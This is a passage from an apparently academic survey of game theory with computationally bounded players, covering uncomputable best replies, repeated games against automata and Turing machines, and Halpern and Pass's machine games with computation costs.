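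The method requires patient players. With a 2,048-bit key and a locked message of the same length, the exchange takes 4,096 rounds, during which player 3 goes unpunished. For these rounds to make up only about 1 per cent of the total weight, each round must count for at least 0.9999975 times as much as the one before. The result gives an approximate equilibrium for a fixed number of players. It applies only to games that are large enough, because polynomial time has no meaning for a single game of fixed size. Gossner used encryption in a similar way in 2000, for three players without discounting, but did not study how hard it is to find the strategies.

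Halpern, Pass and Seeman extend the method to a form of subgame perfect equilibrium, in which punishing must itself be worthwhile. They do this by limiting the length of the punishment. They also have to deal with the fact that once player 2 has published a key, some fast machine has the matching secret key built in. That machine would be a better reply for player 3, even though no efficient method could find it. The punishing players therefore replace their keys regularly, so that a machine that happens to contain one of them gains little.

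## Players that can be any computer program

In a game of fixed length, a program with enough time and memory can find a best reply to any other program by trying every sequence of moves and keeping the one that earns the most. When a game goes on forever or offers infinitely many moves, players who may use any Turing machine, with unlimited time and memory, still cannot play most strategies. Every program is a finite text, so we can put all programs on one numbered list, but no list contains every infinite sequence of moves. Some of the strategies that no program can play are ones a player would badly want.

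### A game that one player can always win, though no program can

The computer scientist Michael Rabin gave the earliest example in *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957). His game has three moves and uses a fixed function g that a program can compute.

1. Player 1 names a positive whole number i.
2. Player 2, who knows i, names a positive whole number j.
3. Player 1, who knows j, names a positive whole number k.

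Player 1 wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise player 2 wins. Chance plays no part, both players see every move, and a program can check who has won. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, explained that the result is surprising because older theorems of Zermelo and von Neumann guarantee that one of the players in such a game has a winning strategy.

Let G be the set of all values that g takes. Player 1 can win, by choosing the right k, only if i + j is in G. Player 2 therefore wins by choosing j so that i + j is outside G, which is always possible if infinitely many numbers are outside G.

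Rabin chose g so that no program can print infinitely many different numbers outside G. The logician Emil Post had shown in 1944 how to build such a set. His method runs all programs side by side and puts into G the first number above 2 that program 1 prints, the first above 4 that program 2 prints, the first above 6 that program 3 prints, and so on. Every program that prints infinitely many different numbers therefore prints at least one member of G. Many numbers still stay outside G. Only the first 99 programs can have put any of the numbers from 1 to 200 into G, so at least 101 of those numbers are left out.

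If a program could play player 2's winning strategy, answering each i with f(i), another program could print 1 + f(1), 2 + f(2), 3 + f(3) and so on. These numbers would all lie outside G, and there would be infinitely many of them because i + f(i) is always larger than i. That contradicts the choice of G, so every program for player 2 loses to some i. Each program loses to infinitely many i, because a programmer could fix a finite number of failures by adding a table of correct replies.

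A program can confirm that a number belongs to G by computing values of g until the number turns up, but computing more values can never confirm that the number won't turn up. A device that could tell whether any given program halts would be enough for player 2. Blass (1972) studied games with computable rules in which the players name numbers forever. Some of these games require far stronger devices. These devices form a hierarchy in which each can answer questions about programs that consult the one below it, and no single level is enough for all of these games.

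Rabin also showed that player 2's program does badly if the same two people play repeatedly. Player 1 can name 1, 2, 3 and so on in successive games, noting the sum i + j each time while computing more and more values of g. Eventually one of those values equals one of the sums. Player 1 then wins every later game by repeating that i and naming the matching k, without seeing the program.

### Finding out what the opponent is

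Player 1 succeeds in Rabin's repeated game by learning about a fixed opponent. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet asked how far such learning can go in a repeated game when one player has no limits and the other uses a finite automaton. They assumed that the automaton is connected, meaning that play can lead from any of its states to any other. Tit for tat is connected, but grim is not, because nothing leads out of its punishing state. Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang restate the theorem and add that a program can play the dominant strategy.

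One way to write such a program is as follows.

1. List all automata with up to n states that fit the play so far, starting with n = 1.
2. If two of them would respond differently to some sequence of moves, play that sequence. The opponent's actual moves can match at most one of the two, so cross out any that fail.
3. Continue until all the automata left on the list would behave identically from now on. Play the best cycle against them for a long time.
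4. Raise n by one and start again, also if the list becomes empty.

Once n reaches the opponent's true size, the conclusion in step 3 is correct. The program can make the periods of profitable play so long that the share of rounds spent on tests tends to zero. Because the automaton is connected, the program can still reach the best cycle after any test.

In some games, the weaker player can choose an automaton that exploits the other player's ability to adapt to every opponent. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The three-state machine below is an example for the prisoner's dilemma. Each entry in the last two columns gives the other player's payoff and the machine's next state.

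| Machine's state | Machine plays | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| taking | D | 0, giving | 1, taking |
| giving | C | 3, taking | 4, punishing |
| punishing | D | 0, taking | 1, punishing |

If the player always cooperates, the machine alternates between taking and giving, and the player averages 1.5. Defecting whenever the machine gives moves it through all three states and averages 4/3, and always defecting averages 1. The best reply is therefore to cooperate in every round, which earns the machine's owner an average of (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. Longer cycles can push the split towards 1 for the stronger player and 3⅔ for the weaker.

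The stronger player would gain from a reputation for refusing such terms, but refusing is never a best reply once the machine is running. The weaker player profits only by committing to the machine beforehand, knowing that the other will adapt. In a zero-sum game the weaker player has no such terms to offer, and Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player can drive any finite automaton, connected or not, down to its security level.

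If the opponent's automaton need not be connected, no strategy is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, because a single test can end the opponent's cooperation for good, as it can when the opponent may be either grim or a constant cooperator. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a "grace period". They compare a strategy only with others that would have made the same moves up to some round, and ask whether it does best from there. A program can meet this standard against every finite automaton. It first steers the opponent into a group of states that the opponent can never leave, where every state can be reached from every other, and then plays as it would against a connected automaton.

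This standard is lenient. A program passes even if it provokes grim during a test and then defects forever, averaging 1, when a player who had always cooperated would average 3. The standard suits a learner who cannot know in advance which experiments are dangerous, but it does not measure the payoff lost by experimenting.

### How long learning takes

Learning can also be extremely slow. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with n states that defects until the other player has made a secret sequence of n − 1 moves. It then cooperates as long as the other player defects. If the other player cooperates, it starts again. The best reply is to play the sequence and then defect forever, which gives an average payoff of 4.

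Until the lock opens, the automaton defects whatever the player does, so its moves give no hint about the secret sequence, and the player can only try possibilities. With n = 21 the sequence has 20 moves, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities. The first 1,048,576 rounds contain fewer than 1,048,576 runs of 20 consecutive moves, so every strategy misses at least one possible sequence. If that sequence is the secret one, the player earns at most 1 in each of those rounds. A well-chosen series of moves, in which the runs overlap without repeating, covers every possibility only 19 rounds later.

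This delay does not affect the long-run average, but it matters a great deal under discounting. For the million rounds to make up only about 1 per cent of the total weight, each round must count about 0.99999999 times as much as the one before. The automaton is connected, so Gilboa and Samet's assumption does not shorten the search.

Fortnow and Whang found that matching pennies is different. The guesser can win 1 in any state of the automaton by making the right guess, so the automaton can't limit that payoff to certain states. They give a program that runs in polynomial time and wins every round against any automaton with n states after a number of rounds polynomial in n.

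1. The guesser plays a fixed test sequence and records the hider's moves. These depend only on the state in which the hider began, so there are at most n possible records.
2. For each record, the guesser builds up a list of guesses that won every round when they followed it. Each time the record comes up, the guesser plays the list and adds one more guess. If heads wins, it goes on the list, and if heads loses, tails does.
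3. If a guess on the list loses where it won before, two different states have produced the same record. The guesser adds the list to the end of the test sequence, which now tells those states apart, and builds new lists. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, this happens at most that many times.
4. Once a list has n² + 3n winning guesses, the hider must have been going round a cycle. The guesser repeats the matching cycle of guesses forever.

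The guesser does not need to know n, because it can start by assuming n = 2 and double that value whenever the assumption leads to a contradiction.

The polynomial bound in this argument is large even for small machines. For 20 states, it is nearly 80 billion rounds, many more than the million it takes to open a 21-state lock. For 100 states, it is about 10^17 rounds, while a 100-state lock takes about 6 × 10^29. A guesser with enough computing time to consult every machine that still fits the play makes at most 192 errors against a 20-state machine.

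If the hider's automaton can toss coins, a best reply may not exist, even in matching pennies. In Fortnow and Whang's example, the hider starts by playing heads. As long as the guesser says tails, the hider moves with probability 1/2 in each round into a state where it plays heads forever. If the guesser says heads before the hider reaches that state, the hider plays at random from then on. Saying tails for k rounds and then always heads earns 1 − 2^(−k) on average, so waiting one more round always raises this average, but a guesser who waits forever loses every round.

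### Best replies that no program can play

When the opponent can be any program, not just an automaton, there may be no program that plays a best reply to it, even if the player knows its code. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) gives two such opponents for long-run average payoffs. One has no best reply at all, and the other has a best reply that no program can play.

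A simple opponent of the former type defects until the player first cooperates. If that happens in round t, the opponent then defects in every (t + 1)th round and cooperates in all the others. A player who defects from then on averages (4t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 2.5 if t is 1, 3.73 if t is 10 and 3.97 if t is 100. Waiting longer to cooperate always raises this average, but a player who never cooperates averages 1.

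For an opponent that has a best reply but no computable one, the proof in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* makes the player's rewards depend on questions that no program can answer correctly in every case. Question t is what program t on the numbered list does when its input is its own number, t. It may print 0, print something else, or run forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can work like this:

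1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2^t, the player should cooperate if program t prints 0 and defect if it prints something else. If it runs forever, either move is fine.
2. The opponent cooperates in every round until it has found a wrong answer.
3. The opponent does not know the answers in advance. But in every round it runs the programs from past tests for a few more steps, and when one of them halts, it compares the result with the player's move in that test.
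4. When it finds a wrong answer, it defects forever.

A player who answers every question correctly can defect in all other rounds and average 4, the most anyone can get in this game. The tests do not lower the average, because there are only 19 in the first million rounds and they become increasingly rare. Such a strategy exists, since each question has a correct answer.

No program can play it. Suppose one did. We could then write a second program that takes a number t, plays the two known strategies against each other up to round 2^t, and prints 1 if the player cooperates in that round and 0 if the player defects. This second program always halts, and it has some number k on the list. If it prints 0 when given k, the player defected, but the correct answer to question k is to cooperate. If it prints 1, the player cooperated, but the correct answer is to defect. Either way the player fails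 test k, the opponent eventually finds out, and the player's average falls to at most 1.

The opponent can enforce a standard it could not meet itself, because the player has to give an answer on schedule, while the opponent only has to check it later.

Nachbar and Zame proved the corresponding result for discounted payoffs in a large class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. A Turing machine can always find a best reply to a finite automaton, but if the opponent may also be a Turing machine, the best reply may not be computable. The loss is smaller under discounting. For any given discount factor, the rounds after some date carry almost no weight, so a program with a long enough built-in table of moves can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff. With long-run averages, such a table doesn't help, because every program in the example above ends up with 1 instead of 4.

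### Polynomial-time opponents and the games that allow them

Fortnow and Whang constructed an opponent that runs in polynomial time, and every program that plays against it falls short of the best possible average payoff by at least 1.5. In certain rounds, the opponent checks whether some program i would have made the same move as the player given the same history, and punishes the player if so. A player following program i always makes the same move as program i, so it is punished in those rounds. The opponent repeats this check for every program infinitely often.

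Finding out what program i would have done may take many steps, so the opponent runs it later, in a phase reserved for that calculation. Each phase is about as long as the whole game before it. If the opponent defects throughout the phase, the player gets at most 1 per round there and at most 4 per round before, so the average falls to 2.5 or less. This happens again and again. A player who always did the opposite of program i in the trap rounds would average 4, but by the same reasoning no program can do that. A grace period does not help, because the traps continue forever.

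The proofs rely on the opponent's power to reward and punish, and *A Complete Characterization* gives the exact condition for average payoffs. Some program has a best reply but no computable one if and only if the most the player can earn in a round depends on the opponent's action. In the prisoner's dilemma, that maximum is 4 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors it is always 1, so a player who knows the opponent's program can run it, see the next move and win.

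An opponent that sets unanswerable questions might lower its own payoff by doing so, and Knoblauch did not show that such a strategy can be part of an equilibrium. It can be if some equilibrium of the repeated game gives the tested player more than the security level, because the opponent can then add the tests to the ordinary threats of the folk theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can cooperate in every round except the tests, and the opponent defects forever after a wrong answer. Both players average 3, as they would without the tests.

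| Stage game | Some program has no computable best reply | Such a program can be part of an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors | no | no |
| Deadlock (like the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer joint defection to joint cooperation) | yes | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt (hunting together pays more than hunting alone) | yes | yes |

The answers in the last column are the same for subgame perfect equilibrium. Punishments must then end, so an opponent who finds a wrong answer in round T punishes only until round T², which is long enough to bring the punished player's average payoff close to the security level each time. A player can give finitely many wrong answers without lowering its long-run average payoff. But a program that gave only finitely many could be corrected by adding a table of the right answers, which leads to the same contradiction.

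The results show that letting players use any program does not restore the standard theory, in which every player can carry out a best reply if one exists. They do not suggest that people or firms face unanswerable questions in practice, since these opponents are artificial and the tester gains nothing by adding the tests.

Even where every program has a computable best reply, there may be no program that replies well to all of them. In matching pennies, Fortnow and Whang's guesser can beat all polynomial-time hiders by going through a list of them. It assumes it faces the first on the list until it loses a round, then the second, and so on, and it wins every round once it reaches the right one. This method works for any set of programs that always halt and that another program can list. It fails for the set of all computable strategies, because for every guessing program there is a hider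 that runs the same program and does the opposite.

A hider can also escape by tossing coins during play, which no list of deterministic programs can match. Megiddo (1994), in *On Probabilistic Machines, Bounded Rationality and Average-Case Complexity*, shows more generally that programs that randomise as they run can do more than a lottery over deterministic programs. In ordinary game theory, a player never needs to randomise to get a best reply, since at least one of the plans in the lottery does as well as the average. A program may need to randomise, because the plan that does as well may be one that no program can play. Megiddo proves that a deterministic best reply exists if the random events the player faces are computable.

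### Cooperation between programs of limited length

When players can use any program in a game with a known last round, the usual conclusion that both defect holds again. Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, limited the size of the Turing machines that players could use. According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, they showed that this limit allows cooperation to be approximately sustained in the prisoner's dilemma, under a certain hypothesis.

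Unlike an automaton, a program can count a million rounds with a few instructions and a 20-bit number. A cap on program length that allows any sensible program therefore also allows one that defects in the last round, unless something else uses up the allowed length.

Suppose the game has 1,000,000 rounds and the players' plan starts with a fixed list of 10,000 moves with no pattern, so a program has to store it almost move by move. Both play the list at the same time, cooperate for the remaining 990,000 rounds, and defect forever if the other departs from the plan. If half the moves on the list are defections, each player averages about 2 points per round during the list and 2.99 over the whole game. Suppose also that the cap is just large enough for this program. To fit in an instruction to defect at the end, a player has to leave out about 20 moves, and a program that guesses them will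 almost certainly get at least one wrong. Defecting at the end gains 1 point, while a wrong guess loses about 2 points in each of the 990,000 rounds after the list.

The example assumes that the program cannot be rewritten to free the 20 bits. If the cap is larger, the players can use a longer list, but the list takes up more of the game and lowers their payoffs. Once both programs can be somewhat longer in bits than the number of rounds, each has room for a complete list of moves, at one bit per round. If each player picks a single program, whichever player cooperates last can then switch to a list that defects in that round.

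This fits Lacôte's condition that one player's shortest program must be much shorter than the number of rounds. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, as it does under a cap on states.

### Why limits on time and memory both remove and create equilibria

Limits on running time and memory have a less predictable effect. Chen, Tang and Wang define an equilibrium relative to a class of programs, such as all polynomial-time programs. Both players' strategies must belong to the class, and neither player can gain by switching to another strategy in it. Narrowing the class can destroy an equilibrium by excluding a strategy it uses, or create one by excluding the deviations that were profitable.

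For both effects they use an examiner like the opponent described above, but with questions that are merely hard. Suppose fast programs cannot answer all the questions in time, while slower ones can. The examiner is a fast program because it can put off checking each answer until later rounds, when the history is longer and it has more time.

- **An equilibrium disappears.** If slower programs are allowed, the examiner and a program that answers all the questions can form an equilibrium. If only fast programs are allowed, the answering program is no longer available.
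- **An equilibrium appears.** Let player 1's program offer a choice, which player 2 makes with the opening move. Player 2 can choose steady cooperation, worth 3 to each player and backed by the threat of permanent defection. Or player 2 can choose to face the examiner, which lets player 2 defect and average 4 as long as every answer is right. A fast program fails sooner or later and ends up with 1, so player 2 does best to choose steady cooperation. If slower programs are allowed, player 2 would rather take the examination, and the pair is no longer an equilibrium.

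Chen, Tang and Wang prove that two classes of programs can each have equilibria that the other lacks, even when their limits are close together. For example, this happens if one class may use about n² steps to choose a move after n rounds and the other may use about n³. The same is true of memory limits, provided that one grows faster than the other and both are at least proportional to log n. It also holds between polynomial-time programs and all programs, and between all programs and all strategies.

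The theorems concern pairs of strategies, and the payoffs may change much less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem's cycles are still equilibria in any class of programs that includes the small automata, because the threats that enforce them deter deviations of any complexity. In the example above, player 1 could drop the offer of an examination, and both players would still get 3.

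A game may have no equilibrium when players are limited to a certain class of programs. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) studies whether firms that compete by building ever faster algorithms and machines can reach an equilibrium. It models this race as a series of finite games, and each player chooses one Turing machine to play all of them. An equilibrium can fail to exist even in a simple contest where the player whose program searches longer wins and any polynomial running time is allowed. Whatever program one player chooses, the other can choose one whose running time is a polynomial of higher degree, so neither ever has a best reply. Yet each game in the series would have an equilibrium if its search times had a fixed upper limit.

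## Charging for computation: machine games with Turing machines

Halpern and Pass let players compute as much as they like but charge them for it. A limit on running time, by contrast, rules out any computation that exceeds it and adds no charge for the rest. As in Rubinstein's model, each player chooses a machine and is charged for its complexity. Rubinstein's charge depends only on the machine, while theirs can also depend on the input.

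In the basic model each player moves once. A game consists of

- m players and a set of Turing machines from which they choose;
- a type tᵢ for each player i, which is the player's private information and the input to the player's machine;
- a probability distribution over the types, which everyone knows;
- a complexity function Cᵢ for each player, which gives a number for every combination of a machine, its input and the random bits it uses;
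- a utility function uᵢ(t, a, c) for each player, where t lists all the players' types, a their actions and c the complexities of their computations.

If player i has type tᵢ and chooses machine Mᵢ, and the machine uses random bits rᵢ, the action is Mᵢ(tᵢ; rᵢ) and the complexity of the computation is Cᵢ(Mᵢ, tᵢ; rᵢ). The player's expected utility is the average of uᵢ over all types and random bits. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, with this average as the payoff.

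Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the effort of switching from a familiar program to a new one. It can also stand for the number of states, which is Rubinstein's measure. Because uᵢ depends on every player's complexity, a player may also care about finishing before the others, as in a quiz show where contestants race to press a buzzer.

### A machine that is best overall but for no particular input

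Halpern and Pass illustrate the model with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 and either says whether it is prime or passes. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. In standard theory, the player always works out the answer. Halpern and Pass charge 2 for any computation that takes two or more steps, while giving a fixed answer takes one step and carries no charge. About 2.9 per cent of these numbers are prime, so the possible machines compare as follows.

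| Machine | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Test the number and answer correctly | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Always answer "prime" | about −971 |
| Always answer "composite" | about −27 |
| Always pass | 1 |

Passing is the best choice overall, but not for any particular number. If the number is prime, the machine that always answers "prime" earns 2, and if it is composite, the machine that always answers "composite" earns 2. In an ordinary game, a player could combine the best action for each input into one strategy, so a strategy that is best overall is also best for every input that can occur. Here, a machine that combined the two fixed answers would have to test whether the number is prime, and the charge for that computation would exceed the gain.

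The comparison for a particular number assumes that the player knows which fixed answer is correct. Halpern and Pass suggest describing a less experienced player as uncertain whether the number is prime. This player would still do best to pass unless the chance that the number is prime were below about 0.1 per cent or above about 99.9 per cent.

Charging for computation also gives value to facts that only save work. In another of their examples, a secret worth $1,000,000 lies in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits gives the player no information about the secret, so its value is zero by the standard measure of the value of information. But it reduces the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. If each try costs 10 cents, finding the right combination costs about $52,000 on average with the 20 digits and about $55 billion without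 them.

### Rock-paper-scissors when randomising costs something

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise without charge, but a charge for randomising can remove it. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Without a charge, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. If the charge for a machine that randomises is slightly higher than for one that always plays the same move, no equilibrium exists.

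1. A randomising player's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the separate moves. So some fixed move does at least as well, and it is cheaper.
2. In an equilibrium, therefore, neither player randomises.
3. If both play fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning, and that player gains by switching to the move that beats the other.

The argument works for any positive charge, but if the charge is small, the players can come close to an equilibrium. If the charge for randomising is 0.01 and both players randomise evenly, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching.

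Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which randomising is free but a player's payoff falls if their program runs for more than 10,000 steps. A program can toss a coin twice and play rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails, and scissors for tails then heads, and start again after two tails. Each move then has a probability of exactly 1/3, but there is no limit on how many tosses this may take. A program that stops after at most T tosses gives each move a probability of the form k/2^T, where k is a whole number, and this is never exactly 1/3. If a program played rock after 10,000 tails in a row, an opponent who always played paper would gain about 10^(−3010) per game. That gain is too small for a person to notice, but it rules out an exact equilibrium.

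Halpern and Pass connect the first version with the fact that people are bad at producing random sequences. They point out that rock-paper-scissors champions cannot be randomising evenly, since every player does equally well on average against an even mixture. Walker and Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players switch the side of their serves too often for the sequence to be random. Halpern and Pass suggest that a player needs only enough randomness to defeat the predictions that the opponent is able to compute.

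For example, a server could use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a few random bits into a long sequence that fast programs cannot predict much better than chance. Suppose the receiver gains 1 point for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, and no fast program guesses right more than 50.1 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 serves, guessing gains at most 2 points on average. If the effort of concentrating outweighs that gain, the receiver does best not to guess, and the server has no reason to randomise better. This explains why a server might settle for imperfect randomness. But a server who visibly switches sides too often is easier to predict, so the explanation covers that case only if receivers find even a simple pattern not worth the effort of exploiting.

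The number of random bits matters most when a game is repeated. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) proves that n-round matching pennies has an equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than γ per round on average by changing strategy if and only if both players have (1 − γ)n coin tosses. To keep the possible gain below 0.1 in a game of 1,000 rounds, each player needs about 900 tosses. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends the result to repeated two-player zero-sum games, where the randomness required grows in proportion to the number of rounds, though some other games need far less.

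If the players' programs must run in polynomial time, √n random bits can be enough for n rounds, or about 1,000 bits for a million rounds. Budinich and Fortnow proved that this is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they can be used to build pseudorandom generators.

### When telling the whole truth costs too much

Designers of auctions and voting rules rely on the revelation principle, which applies to games where players communicate with a trusted mediator who then advises them. For every equilibrium of such a game, there is another mediator with whom it is an equilibrium for all players to report their private information truthfully and follow the advice, and the results are the same. The new mediator carries out the players' original strategies for them, using the information they report. The principle fails when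 communicating or computing reduces the players' payoffs.

In Halpern and Pass's example, two players each hold an n-digit binary number. The two numbers are either identical or agree in at most k places. Both players earn 1 for correctly stating which is the case, but only if they each send fewer than k + 2 digits. Suppose n is 1,000 and k is 9. A mediator can ask for the first ten digits of each number and compare them. If all ten match, the numbers must be identical, since different numbers agree in at most nine places. The players therefore earn 1 by sending ten digits each. A player who reports the whole number earns 0 whatever the mediator does.

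The players in this example leave out digits that the mediator does not need, but they do not lie, so a designer could still ask for truthful answers to short questions. But designers can no longer assume, in general, that they need to consider only mechanisms in which every player reports everything.

Halpern and Pass also use mediators to define the security of a cryptographic protocol, a procedure by which people compute a joint result from their private data without a trusted third party. Roughly, they call a protocol secure if, in every game of a broad class, players who would be willing to give their data to a trusted mediator and use its answer would also be willing to run the protocol with the same data. If the protocol leaked one player's data to another, the leak would hurt that player in some game, and the player would refuse to run the protocol there. Because computers get faster,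 Halpern and Pass require that players would still be willing to use the mediator after a given improvement in speed. Under weak conditions, mainly that players never prefer to compute more, the definition is equivalent to a version of the one cryptographers already use.

### When an equilibrium exists

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players are not penalized for drawing a machine at random, they choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, there are finitely many types, and a program can compute the payoffs and type probabilities to any accuracy.

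1. Treat each deterministic machine as a single action in a one-shot game. Its payoffs are averages over the types and already include the charges. The game is finite, so Nash's theorem supplies an equilibrium in which each player draws a machine from a lottery.
2. Show that some such equilibrium uses only computable probabilities, meaning numbers that a program can approximate as closely as desired.
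3. Write a program that draws from these lotteries.

The second step needs an argument because Nash's theorem guarantees only that the probabilities are real numbers, and for most real numbers, no program can compute approximations to arbitrary precision. Nash found games with rational payoffs in which every equilibrium uses irrational probabilities. But the condition that nobody gains by switching can be written as a finite list of polynomial inequalities in the probabilities. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, if such a list has computable coefficients and a solution in real numbers, it also has a solution in computable numbers. The theorem applies because the computable numbers, like the real numbers, include a square root of each of their positive members and a solution to every polynomial equation of odd degree whose coefficients they include.

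For the third step, the program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections whose lengths are the probabilities. It tosses a coin for each binary digit of a random number in that interval, and stops as soon as the digits determine which section contains the number. For three moves with probability 1/3 each, this takes three tosses on average, and the chance that 20 are not enough is about one in 500,000. But no fixed number of tosses is always enough, so the theorem requires the drawing to be free. The version of rock-paper-scissors with 10,000 free steps does not meet this condition.

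The theorem guarantees that a suitable program exists but gives no general method for finding it. If the payoffs are given only as programs that approximate them, no method can always tell which of two payoffs is larger.

Halpern and Pass defend not charging for randomisation with an interpretation due to Aumann, in which each player uses one definite machine and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about it. This interpretation suits a population of people with different habits better than a tennis player who has to vary serves within a single match.

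### Chess programs with a price

Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai (2007), in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, attach a fixed cost to each deterministic strategy. The cost of a lottery over strategies is the average of their costs, so randomising adds no cost of its own and every finite game still has an equilibrium.

In their example, two people prepare for a computer chess match with a prize of $100,000. Each can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. The table gives White's chance of winning, followed by White's and Black's expected earnings in thousands of dollars, minus the cost of the programs.

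| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55%: 45, 35 | 13%: 3, 37 |
| White buys B | 93%: 43, −3 | 51%: 1, −1 |

White has the advantage whenever both players use the same program. But program B costs $40,000 more than program A and raises White's chance of winning by only 38 percentage points, which is worth $38,000. It raises Black's chance by 42 points, which is worth $42,000. So White buys A, Black buys B, and Black wins 87 per cent of the time.

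With these costs, the players' earnings no longer add up to a fixed sum. Ben-Sasson and colleagues solve this by imagining that each player pays the cost of their program to the opponent. The payment a player receives depends only on the opponent's choice, so it does not affect which choice is best for that player. White's earnings in thousands become 55 and 53 in the first row and 53 and 51 in the second, and Black gets the rest of the 100. This is an ordinary constant-sum game with the same equilibria, which standard methods find quickly. Simple learning rules, such as choosing the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour, also lead to these equilibria.

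The result applies only if a player's cost does not depend on what the opponent does. It would not cover players who rent computers by the minute, because a good opponent makes the game longer and therefore more expensive.

### Discounting payoffs by computing time

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also describe a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. In standard game theory Bob always wins, but in practice Alice can send a number too large for him to factor. They left open how to connect this game to the theory of how hard factoring is.

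Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, study a game in which Alice picks a number and Bob wins if he can factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1, but each player's payoff shrinks by a small fraction for every step of computation. Suppose Alice loses a millionth of her payoff per step, and Bob, who has a faster computer, loses a millionth of a millionth. Alice can produce a random number of 50,000 binary digits in about 50,000 steps and keep 95 per cent of her payoff. If Bob computes for 10^12 steps, he keeps only 37 per cent of his, so even a win would leave him with 0.74. Known factoring methods would take vastly longer than that, so he does better to give up at once and keep 1.

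The theorem covers the limit in which computers get faster and the loss per step shrinks to zero, with Bob's computer at most polynomially faster than Alice's. If factoring is hard on average, there is an equilibrium in which Alice's payoff approaches 2. If factoring is easy, Bob wins in every equilibrium. When factoring is hard, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice sends the number 2 and Bob wins, but Alice moves first and has no reason to choose that equilibrium.

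The result depends on the definition's requirement that any alternative machine Bob considers stay fixed as computers get faster. If Bob could choose a new machine for each speed, he could use one with a built-in list of all the numbers Alice might send and their factors. It would find the answer about as fast as it read the number, and Bob would always win. For numbers of 50,000 digits, the list could have about 2^50,000 entries, which no physical machine could store. A charge for time alone would be small for such a machine, but a charge for program length would rule it out.

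Discounting by time can also give an equilibrium to games with infinitely many actions that would otherwise have none. Without discounting, a contest where each player names a number and the larger one wins has no equilibrium, since either player could always name a larger number. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that with discounting, every game with bounded, computable payoffs has an equilibrium in their sense. In the contest's equilibrium, the players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that the prize is worth almost nothing to either of them.

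### Changing machines in the middle of a computation

A player may learn something during a computation that makes the original choice of machine look wrong. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, adapt sequential equilibrium to such cases. Sequential equilibrium extends subgame perfect equilibrium to games in which players see only part of the situation. In the adapted version, the machine's current state determines what a player knows at each point, whereas in standard game theory the rules of the game do. A player who chooses a machine with few states therefore chooses to forget some information.

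In one of their examples, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the player chooses between a simple machine with no charge and a thorough one with a charge of 0.75.

| Machine | Utility if the input is 0 | Utility if the input is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Thorough | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 | 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 | 2.75 |

The simple machine is better on average, but a player who has just read a 0 would prefer the thorough one. Halpern and Pass therefore give two definitions of equilibrium. In the first, players commit at the start and consider only changes that do not affect the charges for other inputs, so the simple machine is an equilibrium. In the second, players may reconsider at any point, so the simple machine is not an equilibrium. The definitions coincide if the charge for an input depends only on what the machine does with that input, as running time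 does. They differ here because the 0.75 is a charge for having a larger machine, whatever the input. Halpern and Pass compare states to hardware, which a player cannot add halfway through a computation.

If every unused state lowers a player's payoff, each Nash equilibrium satisfies the first definition because, as in Rubinstein's results, players drop the states that play never reaches. This leaves no unforeseen situation in which a machine could respond badly.

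This does not remove every empty threat. Suppose Alice can end a game at once, with 1 for each player, or let Bob choose between 3 for each and 0 for each. Alice should not believe a threat by Bob to choose 0, because carrying it out would hurt him too. But Bob can choose a machine that always outputs the bad choice without reading Alice's move. That machine never reaches a state where Bob learns that the threat has failed, so he never reconsiders. If computation is free, the threat and Alice's decision to end the game satisfy both definitions. With a charge for states, the outcome depends on which choice the model assigns to a machine that halts without writing anything.

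### Tit for tat and the cost of counting rounds

Halpern and Pass explain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round by charging players a small amount for memory. Their payoffs differ from the standard ones.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Player 1 plays D | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

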